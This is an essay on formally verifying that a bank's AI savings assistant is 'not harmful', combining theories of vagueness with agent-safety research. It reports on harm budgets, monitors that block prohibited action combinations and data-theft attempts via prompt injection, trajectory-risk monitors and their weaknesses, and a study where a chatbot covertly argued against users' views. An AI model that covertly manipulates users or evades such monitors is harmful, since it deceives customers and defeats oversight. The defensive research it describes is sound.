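Others can't take this attitude seriously. Smith holds that we can't guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field holds that a rational person can't fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. Stephen Schiffer thinks that confidence about borderline cases doesn't follow the ordinary rules of probability. Ordinary probabilities usually fall when one adds a condition, but if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is both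 as we are of each separately. If MacFarlane is right that there are only constraints, the bank can still use the range from 0.40 to 0.60, but the 5% isn't the probability of anything.

Linguists have a use for probabilities that doesn't depend on a hidden threshold. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017), model a hearer who infers both how tall someone is and what the speaker counts as "tall". The hearer assumes that speakers choose words that are informative enough to be worth the effort. In a simple version for "harmful", the speaker either uses the word or stays silent, and the hearer starts with no preference among thresholds. If s is the share of messages that reach a threshold, the hearer ends up giving that threshold a probability density proportional to

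s × K / (K + s^α)

where α measures how strongly the speaker prefers informative words, and K is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the effort of speaking grows. The first factor counts against high thresholds, which few messages reach. The rest counts against low ones, which would make "harmful" apply to almost everything and tell the hearer little. With α = 2 and K = 0.04, the most probable threshold is the one that a fifth of all messages reach. It is 2.6 times as probable as one that every message reaches, and 2.1 times as probable as one that only a twentieth reach.

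The bank could use this model to estimate what customers are likely to understand by "harmful". But the estimate depends on which messages customers have in mind, so the bank would again have to use a fixed set of messages rather than its assistant's own output. The model also gives some probability to thresholds all the way down the scale, so a bank that wanted no risk could certify only messages that do no harm at all.

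### Why a risk limit is weaker than a proof

With a risk limit of 5% and a uniform distribution, the verifier can still prove that no message exceeds 0.41. But concluding from this that no message is harmful now carries a risk of up to 5%. The bank takes this risk only once, because all the messages share one threshold. If the assistant sends a thousand messages at 0.41, the chance that at least one is harmful is still 5%, but in that case all thousand are. Sending more messages doesn't average out the risk, as it might if each message had an independent chance of being harmful.

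Nobody can check the 5% by experiment either. A laboratory can test its instrument against a reference weight and count the errors, but if epistemicists are right, nobody can ever observe the real threshold, so no record of past cases will show whether the bank's distribution was good. The certificate should therefore state the distribution as well as the risk. Whether a 5% risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to send or withhold a message, which the verifier doesn't decide.

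### When a margin agrees with checking every threshold

*Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes Williamson's view in terms close to supervaluationism. On this view, one sharp interpretation of the language is correct, but others could easily have been correct instead. A sentence is knowable only if it is true under all these interpretations. Yli-Vakkuri quotes Williamson's remark that epistemicism, at least in its simplest form, can "take over and reinterpret" the formal apparatus of supervaluationism.

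For "always not harmful", the two methods therefore certify the same assistants, provided they use the same range of thresholds, make the same allowance for scorer error and accept no risk. With exact scores, both require every message to be below 0.40. They differ in how they report a failure. If the assistant can send A and B, a supervaluationist says the property is neither true nor false, while an epistemicist says it is one or the other but nobody can know which.

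Supervaluationists and epistemicists also disagree about the consequences of a mistake about the range. Suppose the bank certifies a message at 0.39 and later finds that 0.38 was an admissible threshold. A supervaluationist would say that "this message is not harmful" was never true, while an epistemicist would say that it may well be true but the bank didn't know it.

The methods give different results on rules that compare messages. Suppose the rule is that editing must never turn a harmless message into a harmful one, and the editing program replaces C with B. An engineer might try to cover the range from 0.40 to 0.60 by using a threshold of 0.50 and requiring a robustness degree above 0.10. The rule holds if B is not harmful or C is, so its robustness degree is max(0.50 − 0.45, 0.55 − 0.50) = 0.05, which is too low to pass. Yet the rule is true at every threshold, because B scores lower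 than C. The robustness degree allows for B's score rising while C's falls, but a change of threshold affects both messages equally. For such rules, the engineer should check every threshold and keep the robustness margin for the scorer's errors.

Supervaluationists and epistemicists can also differ on how to reason with "definitely". For a supervaluationist, if P is definite and "if P then Q" is definite, so is Q. Magidor argues in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that epistemicists should reject this principle. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. She would count it as definite, although unknowable, that "harmful" refers to being at 0.50 or above. It is also definite that if the word refers to this, then exactly the messages at 0.50 or above are harmful. But it is borderline whether exactly those messages are harmful. Williamson avoids this result by treating "refers"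 as vague too. The example doesn't affect the bank's rules, because they don't mention what their own words refer to, but a verifier built to reason about definitions would have to either use the principle or do without it.

A recent version of epistemicism favours the simple margin over a proof that covers every threshold. In *Vagueness: Two Myths*, Watson (2026) keeps the view that every borderline statement is true or false, but gives up the single threshold. He argues that because people use vague words erratically in borderline cases, the true cases are scattered among the false ones, like black dots in a printed grey. B could then be harmful while C is not, so a proof that covered every threshold would not establish the editing rule. The simple margin still works because only borderline cases are scattered this way, and every message below 0.40 is still clearly not harmful.

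## Proving long trajectories whose single steps look harmless

A message with a degree of harm of 0.02 is far below every admissible threshold, so it will pass the bank's checks whichever theory of vagueness the bank follows. But the savings assistant may write to the same customer for years. Suppose each message persuades her to save slightly more than she can comfortably spare, and adds 0.02 to her total harm. Suppose also that the thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60 apply to totals as well as to single messages. The total reaches 0.40 at message 20 and 0.60 at message 30. By message 30 the assistant has harmed her at every admissible threshold, although no single message reached any of them.

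A proof that no single message is harmful is still correct, but it doesn't cover the messages taken together. The bank also has to prove something about them together, and the most obvious way to do that is a sorites argument.

### The sorites as a proof by induction

Let Hₙ be the total harm after n messages. An engineer might argue as follows:

1. H₀ is 0, which is not harmful.
2. If Hₙ is not harmful, neither is Hₙ₊₁, which is only 0.02 higher.
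3. Therefore Hₙ is not harmful for any n.

This argument has the same form as the inductive proofs that verifiers use for systems with infinitely many states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also runs it in reverse. If a man with one hair is bald and some men are not bald, there must be a smallest number of hairs at which a man is no longer bald. The principle that guarantees this smallest number is equivalent to induction, so anyone who trusts induction and accepts that 30 messages do harm has to accept that one of those messages made the sequence harmful.

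Once the engineer fixes a threshold, a computer will not accept line 2. It will return the step at which the line fails:

| Threshold | Last total that is not harmful | First harmful total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38, after 19 messages | 0.40, after 20 |
| 0.45 | 0.44, after 22 | 0.46, after 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.48, after 24 | 0.50, after 25 |
| 0.55 | 0.54, after 27 | 0.56, after 28 |
| 0.60 | 0.58, after 29 | 0.60, after 30 |

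The mistake goes undetected when someone checks line 2 by judgment instead of calculation. An engineer might add "0.02 never matters" as an axiom, or ask a language model whether one more message is acceptable, given that the earlier ones were. Philosophers call a similar procedure the forced march sorites. A speaker who has said that one grain is not a heap seems bound to say the same of two, then three, and so on up to a million. A monitor that compares each state only with the last one it accepted may likewise accept every state.

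### Which premise each theory rejects

Most theorists blame line 2, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

| Theory | Line 2 as a general claim | Its single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | false | one step is false, and nobody can know which |
| Supervaluationism | false | the five steps in the table above are neither true nor false, and the rest are true |
| Fuzzy logic with Łukasiewicz's rules | true to degree 0.9 | the ten steps from 0.40 to 0.60 are true to degree 0.9, and the rest are completely true |
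| Degree semantics | not part of the meaning of "harmful" | depend on the threshold that the context sets |

Frege and Russell held the more radical view that logic doesn't apply to vague words at all, so there is no valid argument to diagnose. An engineer who replaces "harmful" with "at or above 0.40" before proving anything is in effect taking their advice.

The linguists' answer also explains why line 2 is tempting. In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, Kennedy points out that the premise combines a comparative ("a bit more harmful") with the plain adjective ("harmful"), which behaves differently. If Kim is five millimetres taller than Lee, "Kim is taller than Lee" is true. But "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong, and nobody would call them "the tall one" and "the short one". Analyses like Kamp's, which derive "taller" from "tall", need a cut-off that separates even these two,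 so they have to attribute our reluctance to use such fine cut-offs to how people use the word in conversation.

If Kennedy is right, people who refuse to call 20 messages harmful and 19 not harmful are following a convention about when to contrast two things. Their refusal is not evidence that the twentieth message makes no difference, so an engineer should not take it as an axiom that adding one message never turns a harmless series into a harmful one.

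*Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (Dinis, 2017) models the same temptation mathematically by treating small differences as infinitesimals, which are smaller than every ordinary positive number. Any ordinary number of infinitesimals still adds up to an infinitesimal, but infinitely many can add up to something large. This fits the feeling that one more grain can never matter. It doesn't help the bank, because 0.02 is an ordinary number and twenty of them add up to 0.40.

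### Carrying a running total

Verifiers call a statement an invariant if it is true at the start and every step keeps it true. "The total is below 0.40" is not an invariant of an assistant that simply keeps sending messages. The bank can make it one by storing the total H and letting the assistant send a message with a degree of harm d only if

H + d < 0.40

The proof by induction then works. The total starts at 0. If the assistant sends a message, the check has already ensured that the new total is below 0.40, and if it sends nothing, the total stays the same. So G (H < 0.40) holds on every trajectory, and the total is not harmful at any admissible threshold. If each message adds 0.02, the assistant can send 19 messages. The budget from Łukasiewicz's rule would not have limited the number of messages, since messages this mild use none of it.

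The proof assumes that a message never adds more to the total than its own degree of harm. If it adds less, the limit is stricter than necessary but the method is still sound. Measurement errors also accumulate. If the harm scorer can be off by 0.05, a message scored 0.02 may have a true degree of 0.07, and the bank can certify only five messages instead of 19. A scorer that is accurate enough to check single messages may therefore be too inaccurate to check totals.

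Nineteen messages are not many for an app that people use for years. But some harm wears off. Suppose a tenth of the earlier total fades with each step:

Hₙ₊₁ = 0.9Hₙ + 0.02

The total then never exceeds 0.20, however many messages the assistant sends. It starts below 0.20, and if Hₙ is at most 0.20, then Hₙ₊₁ is at most 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. Hₙ is exactly 0.20(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This result depends heavily on the rate of decay. The total approaches the harm per step divided by the share that fades at each step. With 5% decay, it approaches 0.40 without reaching it. With 4% decay, it approaches 0.50 and passes 0.40 at message 40. The bank also has to know whether harm fades with each message or with each day. If harm fades by 10% a day and the assistant sends three messages a day, the total passes 0.40 on day 11.

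Only some kinds of harm fade. A customer may get over a worrying message within a week, but money lost to a withdrawal charge does not come back with time. The bank should therefore apply the decay only to harms such as distress, and keep a separate running total for money.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's whole task one harm budget instead of a separate limit for each step. Before each action, the program samples possible outcomes and estimates the harm, giving the worst outcomes the most weight. The estimate must fit within the remaining budget. In tests with the language model Llama3-70B, the success rate of attacks through indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) fell from 45.50% to 13.95%. But this method can't prove that a task will be harmless, because the sample may miss a rare and very harmful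 outcome.

Delegation creates another gap. If the savings assistant passes a customer on to a second assistant whose total starts at zero, she can receive another 19 messages. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves by induction that delegating to sub-agents never increases an agent's reach, meaning the resources it may still affect within its budget. The proof works only if each sub-agent's total starts at the amount its parent has already used. Two assistants working at the same time would also have to share one total.

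### Whether small influences add up

Adding 0.02 for every message may be wrong, because a hundred small pushes might have little more effect than ten. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this with 3,160 people. They gave one group a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect had kept growing at the same rate, it would have taken about 85 weeks to match the open conversation.

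This small effect counts against the idea that a long series of tiny influences must eventually have a large effect. It is weaker evidence about whether influences add up, because the chatbot argued only when users raised the topic, so the effect may be small because it had few chances to argue. A savings assistant, by contrast, can bring up saving in every message. People may also resist changing their political views more than they resist saving another €20.

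If the finding does carry over, a running total overstates the harm of many small nudges. The bank's limit would then reject some safe behaviour, but it wouldn't certify anything harmful. It would be more worrying if the scorer gave an open, forceful appeal the same 0.02 as a hint, because the appeal may do far more, and the total could then understate the harm.

### The self-torturer and the harmless torturers

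A bank that profits from each message has a reason to keep sending one more. Quinn (1990) studies this kind of choice in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, which imagines a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body. In the terms quoted by White (2017), the dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out different settings, then either stay where he is or advance by one and receive $10,000. Once he advances, he may never go back. Every advance seems worthwhile, but at the end he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

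Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that this description contradicts itself. Suppose the wearer records how he feels at each setting several times. If every pair of neighbouring settings produced the same pattern of reports, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. So at least one advance must make a difference, even if it only raises the chance of slight discomfort from 18% to 19%. This doesn't require especially fine senses. As voltage rises gradually, some tiny increase will change the reading even on a meter that displays only whole kilovolts.

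They allow that two settings may still be indistinguishable when compared only with each other. If the bank compares customers who received 19 messages with customers who received 20, it may find no extra distress and a clear rise in deposits. It may find the same when it compares 20 messages with 21, and 21 with 22. The bank should therefore also compare customers who received 30 messages with customers who received none.

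In another version of the puzzle, each advance does cause a little more pain, but the $10,000 always seems to outweigh it. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute this to a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similar one and decide by the different one. Neighbouring settings are similar in pain and different in money, so people decide by the money every time and ignore the pain until they compare the two ends of the dial. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who saw where the shortcut led would revise her preferences. Quinn instead holds that a reasonable plan to stop at a certain point remains binding, provided the person who made it foresaw how things would go. The bank can follow either view by fixing the limit of 0.40 before the assistant sends anything and not reopening the question at message 19.

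The philosopher Derek Parfit described a version with many agents in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch a thousand times on his own victim, and each turn made the pain imperceptibly worse. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

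Similarly, 30 companies might each have an assistant that sends the customer one message that is harmful to degree 0.02. Each company can prove that its own running total stays below 0.40, but the customer's total is 0.60. Dividing the 0.40 budget equally would give each company about 0.013, which is too little for even one message. To protect her, the companies would need a shared record of what she has received, or a regulator would have to limit how many of them may contact her. A single company can't prove either of these about its own system.

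### Actions that are harmful only in combination

A running total can detect accumulation, where small harms add up. It cannot detect interaction, where actions that are harmless separately cause harm together, because each action adds zero to the total. Suppose one of the bank's AI agents can read customers' spending records but can't contact anyone, while another can send offers but has no information about the recipients. Together they can put pressure on a customer just when her account is nearly empty, which neither can do alone.

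Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general result about such cases. He describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can also obtain those". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything one can obtain from it by applying the rules repeatedly. With r for reading records, m for messaging and f for the forbidden targeting,

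cl({r}) = {r}

cl({m}) = {m}

cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}

Two agents can therefore reach something forbidden together even if neither can reach it alone, and an example needs only three capabilities and one rule. An ordinary diagram of arrows needs an artificial extra node for "both" to represent this example, because an arrow from r to f would mean that reading records is enough by itself. A safety check that follows such arrows will find no path to f from either agent, so it will find none from the pair.

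Spera says the mathematical observation is not new and that security experts have studied such attacks for decades. His theorem is an argument against certifying parts separately, not against verification, because a program can quickly compute the closure of the combined set and reveal the problem. Writing down all the rules is the difficult part. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks involved a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but not that they are usually dangerous.

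*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* similarly concludes that agents that write and run programs can produce unsafe behaviour as a group even if each is provably safe on its own. It also shows that safety becomes decidable if one limits the agent's context, values and running time. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, like ordinary model checking for linear temporal logic, so a verifier can solve it in principle but may take far too long.

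One practical defence is to check each action against what the agent has already done. Muruaga's system records each session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. To test it, he inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the language model would have resisted the attack. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark. In another, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in a second. The guarantee covers only the combinations that have been prohibited, so someone has to identify the harmful ones beforehand.

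### Predicting violations from the whole trajectory

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict a harmful combination of actions before the agent completes it. They track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, an agent that has seen sensitive data and used the network irreversibly is at the "violated" level. They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, which produced 357 traces (records of everything the agent did). They used 285 of these to estimate how likely an agent at each risk level is to move to each other level at the next step. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimated probability of a violation within a set number of steps is too high.

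They compared it on the remaining 72 traces with a language model that judged each step.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Judge of single steps | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge that also saw recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance. The judge that saw one step at a time missed nearly half of the violations, as one would expect if they came from combinations of steps. When shown the three most recent actions, the judge caught hardly any more violations and raised more false alarms.

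The comparison has two weaknesses. Dhodapkar and Pishori used the same kind of rules to label the traces and to run the monitor. Those rules also check whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said. If the agent had removed the sensitive data first, a judge would have been right to allow the email, but its decision would still have counted as a miss. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their labels may overstate the number of violations.

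The monitor also knew what type of task the agent was doing. All 100 communication traces and 80 of the 100 data-handling traces contained violations, but only 6 of the 157 traces from system administration and debugging did. Flagging every communication and data-handling trace, without looking at the agent's actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%). These figures are so close to the monitor's that the type of task may explain most of its success. A better test would compare the monitor and the judge within a single type of task where about half of the traces contain violations.

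Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs forever without supervision. This follows from how they define the states. An agent cannot unsee data or unuse a tool, so in their model risk never falls, and at every level it has some chance of rising. At the "critical" level, the estimated chance of a violation is 7% per step. The chance of avoiding one for n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which is 48% after 10 steps and less than 3% after 50. Any system with a constant chance of getting worse, however small, and no chance of recovery will eventually fail. As the researchers point out, real agents finish their tasks and stop, and these traces averaged 8.3 steps. The result also doesn't apply to systems that can recover. For example, a savings assistant whose total harm fades by 10% with each message stays at or below 0.20 forever.

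## When the edge of the borderline region is itself unclear

Both the running total and the checks on single messages rely on 0.40 as the lowest admissible threshold. On that assumption, a message at 0.39 is clearly not harmful and a message at 0.40 is a borderline case. But nobody could say why the borderline region should begin exactly there. The bank got its figure by asking a few raters and working in steps of 0.05. If the region begins lower, the bank may have certified messages that are harmful at an admissible threshold.

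Philosophers use the term "higher-order vagueness" when it is unclear where a borderline region begins and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night. It is just as hard to say when twilight begins as when day ends.

### Borderline cases of "definitely not harmful"

Write H(x) for "x is harmful" and Def for "definitely". A message x is a borderline case of "harmful" if

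¬Def H(x) ∧ ¬Def ¬H(x)

that is, if it is neither definitely harmful nor definitely not harmful. If "definitely not harmful" has borderline cases of its own, some messages also satisfy

¬Def Def ¬H(x) ∧ ¬Def ¬Def ¬H(x)

The same can then happen with "definitely definitely not harmful", and so on upward.

Inventing a word for the borderline cases doesn't seem to help. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes Michael Dummett, who imagined using "eminence" for anything between a hill and a mountain. Dummett thought some things would still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Similarly, if the bank added the label "doubtful" to its rating form, raters would probably hesitate between "doubtful" and "not harmful".

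Some borderline regions have sharp edges. The rules for Fine's invented word "nice" didn't settle whether 14 was nice, but it was clear which numbers they left open. The bank's list of five thresholds gives "harmful" a borderline region with equally sharp edges, but nothing in ordinary English suggests that the word has such edges.

*Tolerance and higher-order vagueness* (2017) proposes that, in degree semantics, "definitely" is simply an intensifier, a word that raises a predicate's threshold on its scale. If so, "definitely harmful" might apply from about 0.60 and "definitely definitely harmful" from about 0.65. Each new threshold would be as unclear as the last, so adding "definitely" would make the term stricter without making it more precise.

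### When "admissible" is vague

A supervaluationist can accept all this by saying that "admissible" is vague too. Williams notes that a supervaluationist who explains "admissible" in vague language will regard the boundary between admissible and inadmissible precisifications as vague.

Cobreros (2011) sets out the usual model in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*. The model uses a relation between precisifications instead of one fixed set of admissible ones. Each precisification "admits" itself and some others, and "Def φ" is true at a precisification if φ is true at every precisification it admits.

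Suppose each threshold for "harmful" admits the thresholds within 0.10 of it. Then 0.50 admits the familiar range from 0.40 to 0.60, while 0.40 admits the range from 0.30 to 0.50. At 0.50, a message with a degree of harm of 0.35 is definitely not harmful. At 0.40 it is not definitely so, because 0.40 admits 0.30. And since 0.50 admits 0.40, the message is not *definitely* definitely not harmful at 0.50. In general, "not harmful" survives n repetitions of "definitely" at 0.50 only if

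d(x) < 0.50 − 0.10n

The model works because the relation is not transitive. For example, 0.50 admits 0.40 and 0.40 admits 0.30, but 0.50 does not admit 0.30. If it were transitive, anything definite would also be definitely definite, so repeating "definitely" would add nothing.

### Fara's argument

Supervaluationists explain why nobody notices a sharp boundary by pointing to the borderline cases in between. In a long series of messages, each slightly worse than the last, a definitely harmful message never comes directly after one that is definitely not harmful. The same explanation should work for "definitely not harmful", since nobody notices a sharp boundary there either. Writing N for "not harmful", x′ for the message after x and Defⁿ for n repetitions of "definitely", this gives a gap principle for every n from 0 upward:

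Def Defⁿ N(x) → ¬Def ¬Defⁿ N(x′)

Delia Graff Fara argued in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) that supervaluationists cannot accept all of these for a finite series. Her argument also uses the rule that one may infer "Def φ" from φ, which is hard to refuse if "definitely" means "it is true that". A series of four messages is enough to show how it works, if the first is not harmful and the last is:

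1. Message 4 is harmful, so it is definitely not N.
2. By the gap principle for n = 0, message 3 is not definitely N. By the rule, this is itself definite.
3. By the gap principle for n = 1, message 2 is not Def² N, and this too is definite.
4. By the gap principle for n = 2, message 1 is not Def³ N.
5. But message 1 is N, so three uses of the rule make it Def³ N, which is a contradiction.

A longer series only needs more rounds. Fara pictures someone holding the first item in the left hand and the last in the right. Each gap principle requires moving the right hand one item to the left, and there are more principles than items, so the items eventually run out.

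Cobreros replies by rejecting the rule. If truth at a precisification means truth at every precisification it admits, φ can be true where "Def φ" is not, because admitting is not transitive. One message can then be a borderline case at two different orders, so the right hand doesn't always have to move. He gives a model of a four-item series in which all the gap principles Fara needs are true. The first item is a definite case however many times "definitely" is repeated, as a man with no hair at all surely is for "bald".

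Wright thinks the paradox comes back. Let "absolutely φ" mean that φ remains true however many times "definitely" is put in front of it. If φ is absolutely true, then it is absolutely true that φ is absolutely true, so the step that Cobreros blocked for "definitely" is available for "absolutely". If the gap principles hold absolutely, a contradiction follows much as before.

If thresholds in the bank's model can fall without limit, every gap principle is true, but with a threshold of 0.50, even a message that does no harm fails the fifth "definitely". If no threshold can be lower than, say, 0.10, every message below 0.10 counts as absolutely not harmful, but a message at exactly 0.10 doesn't, so the model has a sharp boundary. A supervaluationist may find this embarrassing, but a verifier could use such a floor.

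### Exact degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic has a similar difficulty with its exact degrees of truth. Halpern points out that even if a statement is vague, the claim that it is true to degree 0.3 is precise. R. M. Sainsbury objects to replacing one sharp line with infinitely many because "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

*The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) treats artificial precision as related to higher-order vagueness but distinct from it. The bank's membership function has both problems. It gives B an exact number, and it has a sharp edge, since "not harmful" is completely true of a message at 0.40 but true only to degree 0.95 of one at 0.41.

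A range of degrees for B, such as the earlier 0.20 to 0.45, still has two exact endpoints. Type-2 fuzzy sets, which Zadeh introduced in 1975, instead give each message a fuzzy set of degrees. For B, the degree 0.25 might be fully acceptable, while 0.40 might be acceptable only to degree 0.3. These new numbers are also exact, and adding a third layer of degrees would introduce more exact numbers.

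For a plain prohibition, the verifier can ignore the extra layer and use the highest degree of harmfulness that can acceptably be assigned, as it would with a range of membership functions. Fuzzy logicians and supervaluationists therefore both need the bank to provide a wide enough range.

### A margin for every level of knowledge

According to epistemicists, the edge of the borderline region is the edge of what people can know. Suppose the bank can know that a message is not harmful only if its degree of harm is below 0.40. On Williamson's account, knowing that one knows requires a further margin for error. If each further margin is 0.05, a message must be below 0.35 for the bank to know that it knows the message is not harmful. The limit for k further levels of knowledge is

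0.40 − 0.05k

It falls to 0.30 at the second level and to 0 at the eighth, where no message qualifies, not even a harmless one.

The margins need not be equal. If each is half the one before, the limit goes from 0.40 to 0.35, 0.325 and 0.3125, and never falls below 0.30. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, objects to the argument itself. He holds that a margin for error applies only to what someone learns from an inexact observation, so she may know that she knows something without any further margin.

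The verifier doesn't have to settle this either. In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, Salow argues that someone can go from one level of knowledge to arbitrarily many without her knowledge improving at all. A certificate is correct if the messages are not harmful, whatever the bank knows about its own knowledge. A second margin makes sense if the bank doubts that 0.40 is low enough, but its size should depend on evidence about how people use "harmful", not on a philosophical argument about levels of knowledge.

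### Could higher-order vagueness be an illusion?

Wright thinks the hierarchy is an illusion, and he examines two reasons for believing in it. One is that colour patches can run from red to orange without a visible jump, which seems to require borderline cases between any two categories. He replies that in a finite series, no vocabulary could describe every patch fully and avoid a jump. If we ask only that neighbouring descriptions be compatible, precise words will do. For example, a growing boy can be described as "exactly 5 feet tall", then "5 feet tall, give or take an inch", then "exactly 5 feet 1 inch tall". Wright attributes the smoothness to our limited ability to tell neighbouring patches apart.

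The other reason is Dummett's claim that a new word such as "eminence" would also be vague. Wright points out that this is a prediction about speakers, which Dummett didn't test. The new word might also change how people use the old ones. A child who sorts toy bricks into red and blue bins will put many reddish purples with the reds, but will move some of them once there is a purple bin. Similarly, raters who can answer "doubtful" may call fewer messages "not harmful" than before, so the bank shouldn't pool answers from the two versions of its form.

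Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that "borderline" is itself vague, since one can build a sorites argument with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that people avoid "borderline borderline" only because such repetitions are confusing. But Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that nobody has to treat a given case as borderline.

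Stewart Shapiro takes a position in between, holding that so-called second-order vagueness is ordinary vagueness in the phrase "competent speaker". Bobzien, in *In defense of true higher-order vagueness*, finds none of his arguments compelling, but Shapiro's view fits the bank's situation well. If someone calls a message at 0.35 harmful, it may be unclear whether she is a competent rater with a lower threshold or has misunderstood the word "harmful".

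### Fine's challenge to borderline cases

Kit Fine goes further in *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020) and rejects the idea that a single case can be borderline. One of his arguments, already given in *The Possibility of Vagueness*, is against defining a vague word as one that has borderline cases. "Harmful" would still be vague if no message were a borderline case of it but some message were a borderline case of "borderline". The definition can be widened to include such messages, but then it can be borderline whether a message meets the wider definition. Fine concludes that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases, just as a row of stepping stones can be uneven although no single stone is.

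On his account, "harmful" is indeterminate over messages x₁ to xₙ if

¬[(H(x₁) ∨ ¬H(x₁)) ∧ … ∧ (H(xₙ) ∨ ¬H(xₙ))]

The formula denies that every message in the range is either harmful or not. But denying this of any single message is inconsistent, so the formula does not pick out B as borderline. Fine also proves that, under very general conditions, a language with a "definitely" operator cannot express the kind of indeterminacy he wants, one that rules out every sharp description of the series. He therefore drops the operator.

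Fine's logic is hard to reason with. In a review of Fine's book, Williamson gives the example of someone who knows that Janet will be at a party and that Janet and John will not both be there. In Fine's logic, this person cannot infer that John will stay away. Most verification programs rely on inferences like this one. *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness* adds that if the language contains any negation that allows proof by contradiction, the kind of indeterminacy Fine wants becomes impossible again.

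If Fine is right, the bank should stop describing B on its own as a borderline case. But it can keep its proofs, because the certificate covers only messages at the mild end of the series, and Fine accepts that those are not harmful.

### Checking a range that is too wide

None of these disputes has to be over before the verifier can start work. Let T be the set of admissible thresholds, which nobody can state exactly, and let S be the set that the verifier checks. If

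T ⊆ S

and the property holds at every threshold in S, it holds at every threshold in T. S may be too large but not too small. If "admissible" is vague, there are several candidates for T, and S has to contain them all. If epistemicists are right, S only has to contain the one real threshold. S has sharp ends, but the bank doesn't claim that the borderline region ends there.

Suppose the bank widens its range from 0.40–0.60 to 0.30–0.70.

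| | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages certified as not harmful | below 0.40 | below 0.30 |
| Undecided messages | 0.40 up to 0.60 | 0.30 up to 0.70 |
| Messages harmful at every threshold | 0.60 and above | 0.70 and above |
| Messages of 0.02 each that the running total allows | 19 | 14 |
| Proofs for a rule that needs every threshold, with degrees in hundredths | 21 | 41 |
| Proofs for a rule with five such words | about 4.1 million | about 116 million |

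Everything from 0.30 up to 0.40 moves from certified to undecided. If the assistant's possible messages were spread evenly over the scale, a quarter of those that used to pass would now fail. Some results about totals also change. When 5% of the earlier harm fades with each message, the total never reaches 0.40, but it passes 0.30 at message 28. Message A still passes, D still fails, and the rule that editing must never turn a harmless message into a harmful one still holds at every threshold. The verifier is therefore still sound under higher-order vagueness, but less complete.

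Specifications that contain the word "definitely" are an exception. Suppose the assistant must report every definitely harmful draft to a supervisor. A draft at 0.65 is harmful at every threshold in the narrower range, so the assistant has to report it. The wider range includes a threshold of 0.70, at which the draft is not harmful, so the draft no longer counts as definitely harmful and an assistant that fails to report it will pass. Widening the range has therefore made this rule easier to satisfy. To be safe, the verifier would need a range that is certainly too narrow. The engineer can avoid the problem by leaving "definitely" out of the rule.

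### Can anyone name an outer limit?

The argument assumes that someone can name a range that is clearly wide enough. "Clearly wide enough" is vague too, but the bank needs only one clear case of it and doesn't have to find where the clear cases end. For example, people who can't say exactly when twilight ends can still name an hour when it is certainly night.

Some words may have no useful clear cases. Some evidence suggested that "harmful" has a minimum standard, on which any harm at all is enough. If competent speakers use it that way, the lowest threshold lies just above 0, and the bank can certify only messages that do no harm. If people disagree about what manipulation is, no range of thresholds on one scale, however wide, will contain every account of it.

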